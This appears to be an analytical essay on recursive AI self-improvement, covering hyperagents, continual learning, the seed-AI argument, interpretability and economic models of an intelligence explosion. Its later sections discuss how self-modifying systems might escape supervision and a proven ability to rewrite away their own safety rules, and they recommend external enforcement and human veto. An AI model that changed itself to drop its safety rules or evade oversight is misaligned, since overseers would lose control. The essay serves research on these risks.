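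Editing the improvement procedure seems to have helped. When the researchers kept the original meta agent throughout, the typical score was 0% on papers and 0.213 on the robot. But a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the two tasks by hand scored 59% and 0.348, with no statistically significant difference from the hyperagents. On programming exercises, the hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. The clearest benefit is that people no longer had to write a new improvement procedure for each kind of task.

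To test whether the gains carried over, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took parts of the evolved agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce a good grader of mathematical olympiad solutions, a task that none of them had seen. The meta agent stayed fixed during these rounds, so the result depended on how good it already was at making improvements:

| Parts taken from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 rounds |
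|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is good evidence that skill at improving agents can transfer between different tasks, although the starting agents again scored zero because of their answer format. The meta agents had mainly learned to keep records. They had written code to track each version's score, and they kept notes on what had gone wrong and what had improved, for example that one version judged papers too harshly and a later one was more balanced.

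The advantage also shrank with time. In a longer test of 200 rounds with an editable meta agent, the transferred agents reached 64% and agents that started from scratch reached 61%, not a significant difference. The earlier experience helped at the start but may not have raised the level the agents could eventually reach. One would expect this if a meta agent can learn to keep good notes fairly soon and the fixed language model then limits performance.

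Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that Yampolskiy's classification separates weak self-improvement, which gets better results from a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, which makes the system better at improving. In their view, no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind. Hyperagents meet the definition of strong self-improvement on a small scale, because their improvement procedure itself improved. But the definition doesn't require the improvement to speed up or continue, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't show either. A system can therefore be "recursive" in the strict sense and still level off.

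### Models that keep changing their weights

A language model that learns something in a conversation normally loses it when the conversation ends. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a form of amnesia in which people keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Research on *continual learning* tries to let models keep changing their weights during use without forgetting what they already know. SEAL did forget some of what it knew when it learned a series of passages.

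Behrouz and his co-authors, most of them at Google, argue that the usual distinction between a network's architecture and its optimiser is an illusion. They describe both as memories that compress a stream of information, made up of words for an architecture and gradients for an optimiser. Many optimisers follow a running average of recent gradients rather than each new gradient alone. The updated average might be, for example, nine tenths of the old average plus one tenth of the new gradient. This average is a small set of numbers that summarises past data, so it is a kind of memory, and the optimiser updates it by a simple learning rule.

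On this view, a trained system is a set of nested learning processes that differ in what they learn from and how often they update. Pre-training, the long first stage of training on text, counts as a very slow form of in-context learning whose context is the entire training set. Once in use, a standard transformer has only the two extremes of update frequency, because its attention responds to every new word while the weights that hold its long-term knowledge never change.

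Behrouz and colleagues built a model called Hope, in which some parts update more often than others. The parts that update often adapt quickly but also forget quickly, while those that update rarely keep what they learn for longer. Another part learns its own update rule. The researchers report promising results on tests such as learning a new language and answering questions about new documents.

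Using such a model changes its weights and, to some extent, the rule that updates them. Each update takes effect as the next text arrives, so the model benefits without a separate training run. The third question is harder, because a model that remembers a new document has gained much less than one that has become better at research in general, and continual learning could provide the first long before the second. Developers who want to change the design, for instance by adding a part that updates at a different rate, will also usually have to train again.

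### Is the distinction only a matter of level?

These cases suggest an objection. Whether something counts as a learning algorithm or a learned one seems to depend on what it is considered relative to. The neural optimiser that Andrychowicz and others trained in 2016 was a learned algorithm relative to the procedure that trained it, and a learning algorithm relative to the networks it trained. The regression layer is a learned algorithm relative to Adam and a learning algorithm relative to w. A hyperagent's meta agent is an output of earlier rounds and the source of later ones. If the labels change with the point of reference, perhaps they can't support any conclusion about how fast AI will improve.

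"Learning algorithm" and "learned algorithm" are roles, like "parent" and "child", and the same thing can have both. But someone who is both a parent and a child still can't be her own parent, and there is still a fact about who came first. The roles are clear once we specify which system is supposed to improve.

Supporters of the distinction can also reply that cost and delay differ between levels, whatever one calls them. Chen and colleagues put improvements during use in order of how long they last, and adding what has to run first makes the differences plain:

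| What changes | What has to run before the gain appears | How long the gain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The examples in the prompt | The model, once | Until the conversation ends |
| Some weights, during use | A short update (under a minute in SEAL) | Typically a session |
| The harness, including its improvement procedure | Tests of the new agent | Until somebody replaces the harness |
| The learning algorithm | A new training run | In every later run that uses it |

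The argument from mathematical equivalence doesn't affect any of these entries. One can describe a prompt as a change of weights, but that change disappears when the prompt does. Even *Nested Learning* partly supports this reply, because its levels update at different rates. It denies that architecture and optimiser differ in kind but keeps the difference in speed, which is the one that matters for how quickly a system can improve itself.

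One weakness of this reply is that cost doesn't always rise from one row of the table to the next. Karpathy's nanochat can now train a small model from scratch in under two hours, while the Darwin Gödel Machine spent two weeks on a harness. Anyone making a claim about speed should therefore give the actual time and cost of the change instead of inferring them from its level.

We also can't infer much about the limits of what a procedure can learn from how much compute and time it needs. An inner procedure that needs little compute could in principle learn almost anything that a compute-intensive outer one can, if the outer training had made it general enough. The regression layer is far from this, since it can take only one step and learn only linear rules. A large model with a long context and good notes is much closer, but nobody knows how close.

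The large gaps between the rows are features of current systems and could shrink. Today, an argument from "models learn a new task in seconds" to "models will improve themselves in seconds" leaves out a step, because learning from one prompt doesn't make a frozen model any better at learning from the next. Continual learning could supply that step. If a model updated both its long-term weights and its update rule every day, and the gains carried over to AI research, developers would no longer have to wait for a separate training run, and most of the difference in delay would disappear. Hope makes modest progress in that direction, but better memory for new texts falls far short of a general improvement in learning.

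## The argument from a program that rewrites itself

The best-known argument for very fast self-improvement is about a program that reads its own code, improves it, and then uses its better abilities to look for further improvements. A model that updated both its long-term weights and its update rule would resemble this program. The argument is older than modern neural networks. People still apply it to them, but "its own code" can then mean several different things.

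In Good's version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a machine would design other machines, much as engineers do now, rather than rewrite itself. Yudkowsky turned this into an argument about a single program. The default scenario in his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a "seed AI", designed for self-improvement, that becomes superintelligent extremely quickly. The Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* defines the term as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help, perhaps starting with very little intelligence. According to a talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2007), such a program would need a model of its programming language, its own code, its hardware and the logic it uses to reason, and it could change any of its parts.

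In 2008 Yudkowsky described an AI that sets out to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving its memories. Once the AI installs the new algorithm, everything that relies on memory works better, including its search for the next improvement. His essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that a process that is good at developing other processes should either stall or take off when applied to itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely.

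### Five premises and three kinds of code

Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. A system's code determines what it can do.
2. A good enough AI can read its own code and find ways to improve it.
3. The changes take effect quickly and cheaply.
4. Each new version is better at finding and making the next change.
5. Improvements don't become harder to find so fast that the process stalls.

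If all five hold for long enough, the system improves faster and faster, and it could overtake people before they have time to react.

These premises require much more than self-modification, which is common and mostly unremarkable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang give the example, from Yampolskiy's classification, of computer viruses that keep altering their own code without getting better at anything. An optimising compiler, which turns source code into fast programs, can improve itself. If its developers run it on its own source code, they get a faster compiler. But the faster compiler applies the same optimisations, so running it on the source again produces an identical program. The fourth premise fails because the new version works faster but doesn't make better changes.

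Readable code isn't enough either. People wrote most of the AI programs of the twentieth century by hand and could read every line. Hall reports that attempts to build an AI that keeps improving itself had nevertheless failed for half a century by 2007, and that the idea had become known as the "bootstrap fallacy". The attempts probably failed because the programs were bad at programming. Current language models are much better at it, which makes part of the second premise far more plausible than it was in 2001, but nobody wrote the computation that gives them this ability.

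For a hand-written program, all five premises are about the same source code. For an AI agent built on a neural network, "its code" could be the weights, the training code or the code of the harness, and the premises come out differently for each:

| Premise | Weights | Training code | Harness code |
|---|---|---|---|
| It determines ability | Almost entirely | Only with data and computation, and only for later models | Partly |
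| An AI can read and improve it | Barely, so far | Yes | Yes |
| Changes are quick and cheap | Yes | No, they need a training run | Usually |
| The next version makes better changes | If the edit improves research ability | If the new model is better at research | To some extent |
| Improvements keep coming | Unknown | For many years so far, with growing computation | They tend to level off |

No column supports the whole argument.

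### The weights

The weights fit the first premise well. The program that runs a neural network is short and fairly generic, and almost everything that distinguishes a capable model from a useless one is in the weights. The third premise holds too, since overwriting some of the weights takes seconds and affects the model's next answer.

The second premise is the problem. Even the small model in the main SEAL experiment has about seven billion weights. If writing down each weight takes five tokens, the full list takes 35 billion, and a model that can read a million tokens at a time could read only 1/35,000 of it at once. Software can process the full list easily, so size is only part of the difficulty. The weights also have no names or comments, and they aren't clearly divided into parts with separate functions. Even the tiny modulo-113 network took researchers a lot of work to understand.

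In an ordinary program, someone can replace the routine that looks up memories without changing the memories, as in Yudkowsky's example, but a neural network has no separate routine to replace. Changes to a network are also harder to check, because someone who edits weights may not know which other tasks use them, whereas a programmer can test a new routine by itself.

Yudkowsky seems to have been aware of this kind of difficulty. In the discussion that followed his essay, he said that a poorly written mess of an AI, without the insight to make changes better than random ones, would get much less out of self-improvement and would probably stay inert. In 2001, he had contrasted an AI containing neural networks that it can't see into with one that understands its own goals and can change them at will. He regarded the second as the more cautious assumption for safety planning. Assuming this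 is sensible when preparing for the worst, but it isn't evidence that real systems will have that kind of understanding and control.

An AI might not need to understand its weights to edit them well. Programs can predict how a protein will fold without giving anyone a simple theory of folding, and perhaps an AI could learn to predict which edits would help. However, gradient descent already finds a useful small change to every weight at once, using only about three times as much computation per training example as running the network. It also uses a score for the network's output, which an AI that examined only the weights would not have. Fine-tuning a model therefore usually takes less computation than predicting which edits would make it behave as developers want.

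Deliberate editing would be most useful for large changes that a series of small steps is unlikely to reach, such as adding a new circuit for some kind of reasoning. This seems possible in principle, but direct edits have so far contributed little to what language models can do, and it is unclear how soon that will change.

### The training code

A common reply to the point about unreadable weights is that the point concerns the wrong code. On this view, weights are like *compiled code*, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the source code people write. Programmers can rarely understand compiled code and hardly ever edit it. They change a program by editing the source and compiling it again. The source code of a language model would then be its architecture, the code that collects its data, the training code, and the software that uses the finished network, all of which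 an AI can read.

The reply is right that an AI doesn't need to read its weights to improve its successors. Karpathy's agent made nanochat train faster without looking at any weights. But the analogy with compiling is misleading in two ways.

The obvious difference is that programmers often compile a program many times a day, whereas training a large model takes weeks or months and an enormous number of chips.

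Source code describes what a program will do, but training code doesn't describe what the trained model will do. A programmer who finds a mistake in a tax calculator can look for the line with the wrong rate. The script that trained the modulo-113 network contained none of the trigonometry the network learned to use. Suppose an AI notices that it loses track of long projects because its working memory is too small. If programmers had written its mind by hand, it might find the memory routine and enlarge the memory. In training code, it would probably find a limit on how much text the network can take in, but no line that makes the model lose track. It could try a different architecture, more examples of long projects, or rewards for finishing them, but it would have to train models to see which helped.

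So improving L mostly takes experiments, and even an excellent AI researcher couldn't skip all of them by reading the code more carefully. Much of the "source" is also data rather than code, and nobody can predict exactly what a model will learn from trillions of words by reading them.

On this reading, an AI that improves L also helps its successors rather than itself. The fourth premise can still hold, because the next model may be better at research and can continue the work. But the argument returns to Good's version, in which machines design other machines. Good claimed only that the machines would leave human intelligence far behind, so he didn't need to assume anything about how long each design takes to build. Yudkowsky's claim that this would happen extremely fast also depends on that time.

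### The harness code

The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to a program that rewrites its own source code. The second and third premises hold for it, and the fourth partly holds, because better agents seem to make somewhat better changes.

The first is much weaker here. Putting a newer model inside the finished agent raised its score further, without any change to its code. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang similarly count the self-modification of another system, the Gödel Agent, as partial, because it rewrites the code that organises its work but not the model that this code calls.

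This limit is looser than it may sound, because a harness can include new tools. People are very bad at working out by hand whether a large set of logical conditions can all be true together, but without changing their brains they have written programs, called constraint solvers, that often do it quickly. An AI could likewise write itself solvers, simulators and databases, and become far more capable with the same weights. These tools would help most with problems that an exact procedure can solve, and less with deciding which research question is worth asking, where the model's own judgement matters most.

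An agent can also add a training run to its harness, for example one that fine-tunes the model it uses. Its rewrites could then change the weights, but each change to the weights would take as long as the training run.

### Switching between the readings

Arguments for very fast self-improvement can sound convincing because each premise is true of some kind of code. Someone might argue:

1. A model's code determines what it can do.
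2. AI models can already read and improve code.
3. An agent can change its own code in minutes.
4. So an AI could soon be rewriting what determines its abilities every few minutes.

The first statement is true of the weights, the second of the training and harness code, and the third of the harness. The conclusion follows only if all three are true of the same kind of code.

An argument about self-improvement will greatly exaggerate its speed if it takes the size of each gain from training but the delay between gains from harness edits. Suppose each change makes a system 10% better. With one change an hour, as harness edits might allow, the system would be almost ten times as good after a day. With one change every three months, as training might allow, it would be 46% better after a year. Real gains wouldn't stay at 10%, but the exaggeration would be similar in size.

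### Introspective and extrospective self-improvement

People discussing the argument online have suggested separate names for the two processes. In *introspective* self-improvement, a system observes and changes its own thinking, as Yudkowsky's seed AI would. In *extrospective* self-improvement, AI systems do the work that human AI researchers do now, such as reading papers, writing code and running experiments. The result is a better model, which may be different from the one that did the work. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training code is extrospective.

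The two terms don't correspond exactly to f_θ and L. An AI that edited the weights of another model would be changing a learned algorithm, but it wouldn't be examining itself. SEAL is an intermediate case, since the model writes its own training data but learns from that data through a fixed procedure it doesn't need to understand.

Some people object to calling the extrospective kind "recursive self-improvement" because no single system improves itself. The broader usage is now common, and the choice of term matters little, but a conclusion about one process may not hold for the other. Speed is the main example, but the two processes also differ in how easily people can supervise them. Extrospective research leaves code, training runs and test results that people can inspect, and they can refuse to start the next run. A system that adjusted its own processing while it was thinking might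 leave much less to inspect, and the changes could take effect before anyone checked them.

The processes also differ in what happens to the system's goals. A program that understood how its code represents its goals could try to leave that part unchanged. An AI that trains a successor from random weights would face the same problem as human developers, who have to get training to produce the goals they want. If it cared about its own goals, it might be reluctant to train a successor that might not share them, which could slow the process down. Readable code would only partly solve the problem. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note, a consistent formal system can't prove its own soundness, so a program couldn't fully certify by proof a successor that reasons in the same way, and would have to accept weaker evidence, such as tests.

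### What unreadable weights don't rule out

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. They may argue that an intelligence explosion can't happen with neural networks because recursive self-improvement requires a system to read its own code, and neural networks can't read their own weights. The premise about weights is roughly true today, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

Human researchers can't read the weights of large models either, yet they have quickly raised training efficiency by changing L and D and testing the results. An AI that could do this work as well as they do could keep improving AI without any insight into its own thinking. If it were cheaper or faster, or if a company could run many more copies of it, progress would probably speed up.

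Some defenders of the classic argument therefore say that self-rewriting was never essential to it. Its purpose, they say, was to show that an AI as good at AI research as its makers wouldn't have to stop at their level, because it could at least do what they had done. If some other process takes AI past that level sooner, the conclusion is still true. An AI might become able to invent extremely dangerous technology before it could understand its own workings. Self-rewriting is also likely to be easier for a cleanly designed program than for a huge, opaque network, so it may play no part until late, if at all.

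This is a good defence of the claim that AI could go far beyond human ability, but a poor defence of the claim that it would do so in days or weeks. Someone who expects a very fast takeoff mainly because they imagine a program editing itself should become less confident on learning that leading AI systems can't do this. Suppose they give very fast improvement a 60% chance if AI can edit itself directly and 20% if it has to work through training runs. Once they accept that AI has to work through training runs, they should say 20%. To stay at 60%, they need a separate reason to expect improvement through training runs to be about as fast.

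Some people expect important abilities to arrive suddenly, so that a model which can do one science well can soon do them all. They also think that an AI might combine expert knowledge of neural networks, chips and software in ways that separate human specialists don't. Others expect gradual change. If AI improves AI by ordinary research, it should make that research slightly faster before it makes it radically faster, and people would see the change coming in the rate of progress. Recent coding agents fit the gradual picture fairly well. They write programs much as people do, with the same languages and tools, and they have become useful for AI research around the same time as for other software work. This counts against an older expectation that AI would have a special talent for code and would use it on itself before it could do much else.

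An intermediate sceptical position is that AI can improve L, but each attempt takes a full training run, so searching through thousands of designs would be prohibitively expensive. Tests on small models already avoid much, but not all, of this expense.

### Could interpretability make self-editing practical?

Interpretability is the study of what a network's weights compute. If it advanced far enough, an AI could understand weights as well as overwrite them, and the first three premises would all hold for the same kind of code. The classic argument would then apply to neural networks much more directly.

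AI systems might be well suited to this research. Much of it consists of examining small circuits one at a time, guessing what each does and testing the guess by changing the circuit. This is slow for people, but a company can run many copies of a model in parallel. If 1,000 copies each took a minute per circuit, they would examine a million circuits in about 17 hours. Nobody knows whether large models divide into circuits neatly enough for this to work.

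Understanding a network also doesn't guarantee a way to improve it. Researchers understood the modulo-113 network almost completely, but their edits to it had little practical value. A large model probably has more flaws to find. An AI might discover that a circuit for checking proofs fails on long ones, and repair it or replace it with a call to ordinary software. It might also learn why training had produced the flaw and correct L, which would help every later model. Correcting L doesn't require editing weights, and could be more valuable than fixing the circuit.

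Zhang, Yuan and Zhang propose that a system has to cross an *introspection threshold* before it can keep improving itself. They borrow the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that a machine below some level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. His self-reproducing machine carries a blueprint of itself. One part builds what the blueprint describes, another copies the blueprint, and a controller attaches the copy to the new machine.

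In the corresponding program, a description of the program's own code takes the place of the blueprint. A theorem from the mathematics of computation, Kleene's second recursion theorem, guarantees that such programs exist. In each round, the program

1. recovers its complete source code, e, from the description;
2. simulates running e for at most T steps;
3. evaluates what happened in the simulation;
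4. writes a modified source code, e′, which runs in the next round.

In symbols,

e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

where f_T is the simulation, V the evaluation and M the modification. The limit T is there because a program without one might simulate itself forever.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must contain a description from which it can rebuild the whole, and something to read that description. They conjecture that a system can't sustain recursive self-modification without this structure. They add that neither result guarantees improvement, which depends on how good the evaluation and the changes are.

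They then conclude that language models have only fragments of this self-knowledge, or "quasi-introspection". The experiments they review had mixed results. Binder and others found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests some private access to its own workings. Song and others tested 21 models on judgements about language and found no such advantage. In related work, models could estimate the setting that controls how random their answers are, but they were no better at estimating their own setting than that of other models. Another group found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity. Claude's mistaken account of how it does addition is consistent with these limits. There is also no established evidence that any deployed language model can inspect and control its own weights.

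This is a good reason to distrust what a model reports about itself, but it matters less for self-editing than the paper suggests. Song and others count something as introspection only if it is more reliable or takes fewer resources than what an outside observer could do. An AI doesn't need introspection in this sense to edit itself. A company could give it a file containing a copy of its weights, along with good interpretability tools, and it could study the copy as it would any other network. It currently lacks good enough tools, but so do human researchers.

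The structure that the theorem requires may also be easier to get than it looks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say that the description needn't be a literal copy of every weight. The training code, the data and the random starting numbers together determine the weights, at least if the hardware does its arithmetic identically each time, so someone could rebuild the network from them. The training code is also readable. An automated laboratory with access to all three could therefore arguably count as a system with its own blueprint, even if no model in it could understand a single weight. But rebuilding the network from this blueprint requires a training run, so the laboratory could meet the formal requirement and still improve slowly.

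Another detail in the paper makes introspective and extrospective improvement look more alike. A program can't safely overwrite the instruction it is carrying out, so in the paper's solution it writes its new core into unused space, switches control to it, and only then overwrites the old core. For similar practical reasons, an AI that could edit its weights would probably edit a copy, test it, and switch over if the tests went well. It would in effect be building a successor, but one that needed no new training run and kept most of what the original had learned.

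Better interpretability tools would therefore have mixed effects on safety. They would help people check what a model is doing, but they could also help the model change itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that the kind of self-rewriting program they study can turn itself into any source code in a finite number of steps, including versions without its original safety rules. They recommend enforcing the rules from somewhere the program can't write to and letting people veto changes. For an AI with access to its own weights, this would mean that a separate system and the people running it must approve an edited copy before it replaces the original.

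## The feedback loop that runs through both algorithms

If AI systems improve AI by doing research rather than by editing themselves, the feedback loop involves both the learning algorithm and the learned one. A better learning algorithm produces a more capable trained system, which helps find a better learning algorithm. Whether progress then speeds up or gradually stops depends on how strongly each affects the other. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published an economic model that treats the two separately.

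### Two quantities and a threshold

Training efficiency, written A, is a property of the learning algorithm. If a new method needs half as much computation to reach the same capability, A doubles. Capability, written C, is a property of the trained system (C stood for computation in an earlier formula). In the model, C depends on A and on T, the amount of training computation. The speed at which A rises, written Ȧ ("A-dot"), depends on the human researchers, on how much AI helps them, and on A itself, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder.

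An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. For example, ε(C,A) is the percentage by which capability rises when training efficiency rises by 1%. If the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, progress in A accelerates when

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The first term measures the direct effect of earlier discoveries on later ones. The product measures the loop through the trained system, in which better training makes the AI more capable and so speeds up research. The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage. If A is 1% higher, the amount researchers add to it each year must also be 1% higher to keep its growth rate the same.

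Suppose that a 1% gain in training efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, that a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%, and that the direct effect of earlier discoveries is 0.3. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is less than 1, so each doubling of A takes 23% longer than the one before. If one doubling took six months, the next two would take about 7.4 and 9.1 months. If a 1% gain in capability instead speeds up research by 1.6%, the total is 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. After a six-month doubling, the next two would then take about 5.6 and 5.2 months.

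The loop through AI matters because the direct effect is rarely enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that ε(Ȧ,A) is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

The condition is about acceleration rather than speed. Progress can be very fast even when the loop is below the threshold, if many people and chips are working on AI research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and points out that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research is amplifying itself. In his basic model, adding computation or researchers speeds everything up without moving the loop closer to the threshold. When a loop is slightly above the threshold, the acceleration may also be too weak to notice at first. Few people could tell successive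 doubling times of 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months from ordinary variation.

### How close the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of where the loop stands. They asked how much extra research effort AI has to provide for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has the effort that goes into AI research, counting both people and chips. They therefore assume that a 1% increase in effort eventually yields a 1% increase in efficiency.
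2. Judging by how the index rises with training computation, tripling training efficiency adds about seven points.
3. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate without more people or chips, those seven points of capability have to triple research effort. That works out at about 15% per point, continuously compounded.

They then estimated how much AI contributes, using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the older model came out in early 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling training efficiency would increase research effort about 1.9 times, less than the threefold increase needed. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, although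 Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

Neither the 9% nor the 15% is reliable. Engineers estimated the fourfold gain for their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Making engineers faster also doesn't increase research effort by the same factor, because experiments need chips as well as people.

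However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first ten points raised productivity from 1 to 1.5 and the last six raised it from 1.5 to 4, the average would still be 9%, but the last six would have added about 18% each, which is above the threshold. A pattern like this is plausible because a model that can only complete lines of code helps much less than one that can run an experiment.

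The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. If training efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates when it includes post-training, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If research effort has been growing more than threefold a year, the threshold rises. Research effort may be growing that fast now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation spent on running models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how their research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI models, so the current growth of research effort is also uncertain.

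The estimate also assumes that a gain in training efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in training computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods help more in larger runs, which is evidence against this assumption. Given these uncertainties, the calculation is more useful for showing what to measure than for determining whether the industry is above or below the threshold.

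### The case for an explosion

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) reach a more dramatic conclusion. They consider a later time, when AI can do every part of AI research, and ask what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing then. They count everything except hardware as "software", including training methods, data, prompts and harnesses.

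Their central quantity is r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the last, but the AI systems doing the research have also become twice as productive, so the doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. For example, if r is 3 and the first doubling takes one month, the next three would take about 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.5, each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

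Cunningham and colleagues call r the return to research and set it at 1. Eth and Davidson assume that doubling software also doubles the research labour available. This link is much weaker in the 2026 estimate, where a 1% gain in training efficiency increases research effort by only about 0.6%. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Today AI mostly assists human researchers, so the work it can't do limits how much a better model speeds up research. If AI took over all of that work, the link could rise to about 1, and the outcome would depend on r.

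Estimates of r come from comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Epoch AI estimated an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, for training image-recognition systems, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant case. Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that find ways to satisfy logical conditions. After allowing for improvements that these figures leave out, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers would no longer be getting more chips, and put the chance of an explosion in that case at 30% to 60%.

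Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give the adjustments one at a time:

| Consideration | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training can produce more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompts and harnesses also improve | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
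| Researchers can no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. Their simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. In the simulations, r falls as software approaches its limits, so even the explosive cases eventually slow down.

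An estimate of 1.2 is only slightly above the threshold, and every row involves a good deal of judgement. If any one of the upward adjustments is too large by a fifth, r drops to about 1, so Eth and Davidson's wide range of probabilities is more informative than the median. The argument shows only that diminishing returns might not stop the process.

### Capability that comes from more chips

Many arguments use a single number for "how good AI is" to represent both training efficiency and capability. One resulting mistake is to treat capability that a company gained by buying more chips as a sign of a better learning algorithm.

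Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. By their figures, 4.5-fold growth adds about 10 points a year to the capabilities index, and a threefold gain in training efficiency adds about 7. Someone who credited all 17 points to better algorithms would conclude that training efficiency was growing by a factor of 13.5 a year instead of 3. Their forecast for a fixed number of chips would then be 17 points a year, when the same trends support only 7.

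The mistake is worse if better methods need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which

C = min(A, T) × T

Here, raising A increases capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, even the best possible learning algorithm would add nothing without more chips. They don't claim that AI works like this, but the example shows how an excellent record of algorithmic progress could end once computation stopped growing.

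Capability that comes from chips can still be part of a feedback loop. A better model earns its developer more money, which the developer spends on chips to train a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a longer version of their model, and it could help produce an acceleration even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone. But the chip loop requires customers, investors, factories and electricity, so anyone who relies on it can't also assume that a company could do everything with the chips it already has.

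### Progress that stays inside AI research

An AI can get better at AI research without getting better at everything, because the loop only requires the capabilities that improve A. Cunningham and colleagues call these capabilities *narrow*, and call the ones that matter to the rest of the economy *broad*.

The condition doesn't include the broad capabilities. A system could become very good at making training code faster while barely improving at managing a hospital or judging whether a legal argument will persuade a court. Progress in training efficiency would accelerate, and progress on AI researchers' benchmarks might too, without much change elsewhere.

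Broad capability will accelerate too only if gains in training efficiency don't lose too much of their effect on it. Suppose the loop's total is 1.1, but each 1% gain in A makes the next gain 0.2% less effective at raising broad capability. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for broad capability adds this change to the total, giving 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. Training efficiency would then accelerate while broad capability did not. This could happen if, for example, the broad abilities needed data that faster research on algorithms couldn't supply.

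Narrow progress might also make broad progress more likely, though it wouldn't guarantee it. A system that was only good at improving AI might discover a method for learning from very few examples, or for updating a model's weights safely during use. Such a method could make later models much better at unfamiliar work. Anyone predicting rapid effects on the whole economy should say which abilities they expect to improve and why progress in AI research would improve them.

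### More copies or better ones

Training efficiency is also easy to confuse with runtime efficiency. The two often improve together. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's measurements for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled every 16 months and runtime efficiency every 15. But some techniques, such as quantisation, mainly raise runtime efficiency.

Eth and Davidson also describe a case in which training efficiency grows faster than the efficiency of running the model. Suppose a new method halves the size of a language model without making it worse. The smaller model takes half as much computation to run but only a quarter as much to train, because it needs half the computation for each piece of text and about half as much text. So a fourfold gain in training efficiency can come with only twice as many copies on the same chips.

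Many models of an intelligence explosion measure AI progress by the number of copies a company can run. Ord points out that such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI labour grows very rapidly but the AI systems don't have to become more intelligent. He regards this as a lower bound on what could happen, since the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

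A labour explosion could still be enormous. According to Eth and Davidson, the chips used to train a leading model can probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards, each producing about ten words a second. But if no copy can come up with a better architecture, doubling their number may not help. Copies also duplicate work by trying the same ideas, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect.

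Davidson and Houlden try to account for better models as well as more copies. They measure software progress in doublings, where one doubling is any improvement as useful for AI research as doubling the number of copies. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two of these doublings, or four times as many copies, because the company can use the gain to train a better model. As evidence, they cite small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

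This conversion accounts for the jump from 1.4 to 2.8 in their table. If doubling training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, and the other adjustments stayed the same, the final estimate of r would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down.

Davidson and Houlden test their estimate by counting only gains in runtime efficiency, not capability, which gives an r of about 1 to 2. However, this calculation leaves out the downward adjustments for fixed hardware and worsening returns, which cut r from 4 to 1.2 in the main calculation. The same proportional cut would bring 1 to 2 down to about 0.3 to 0.6. That cut might be too large here, since researchers can often test a more efficient way to run a model without training a large one. Still, the test supports an explosion from extra copies alone less than it seems to.

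### Experiments need chips too

Even if AI provided unlimited research labour, the researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. How much this would slow them down depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Davidson and Houlden use a formula that allows some replacement. In their median case it is

research input = √(labour × computation for experiments)

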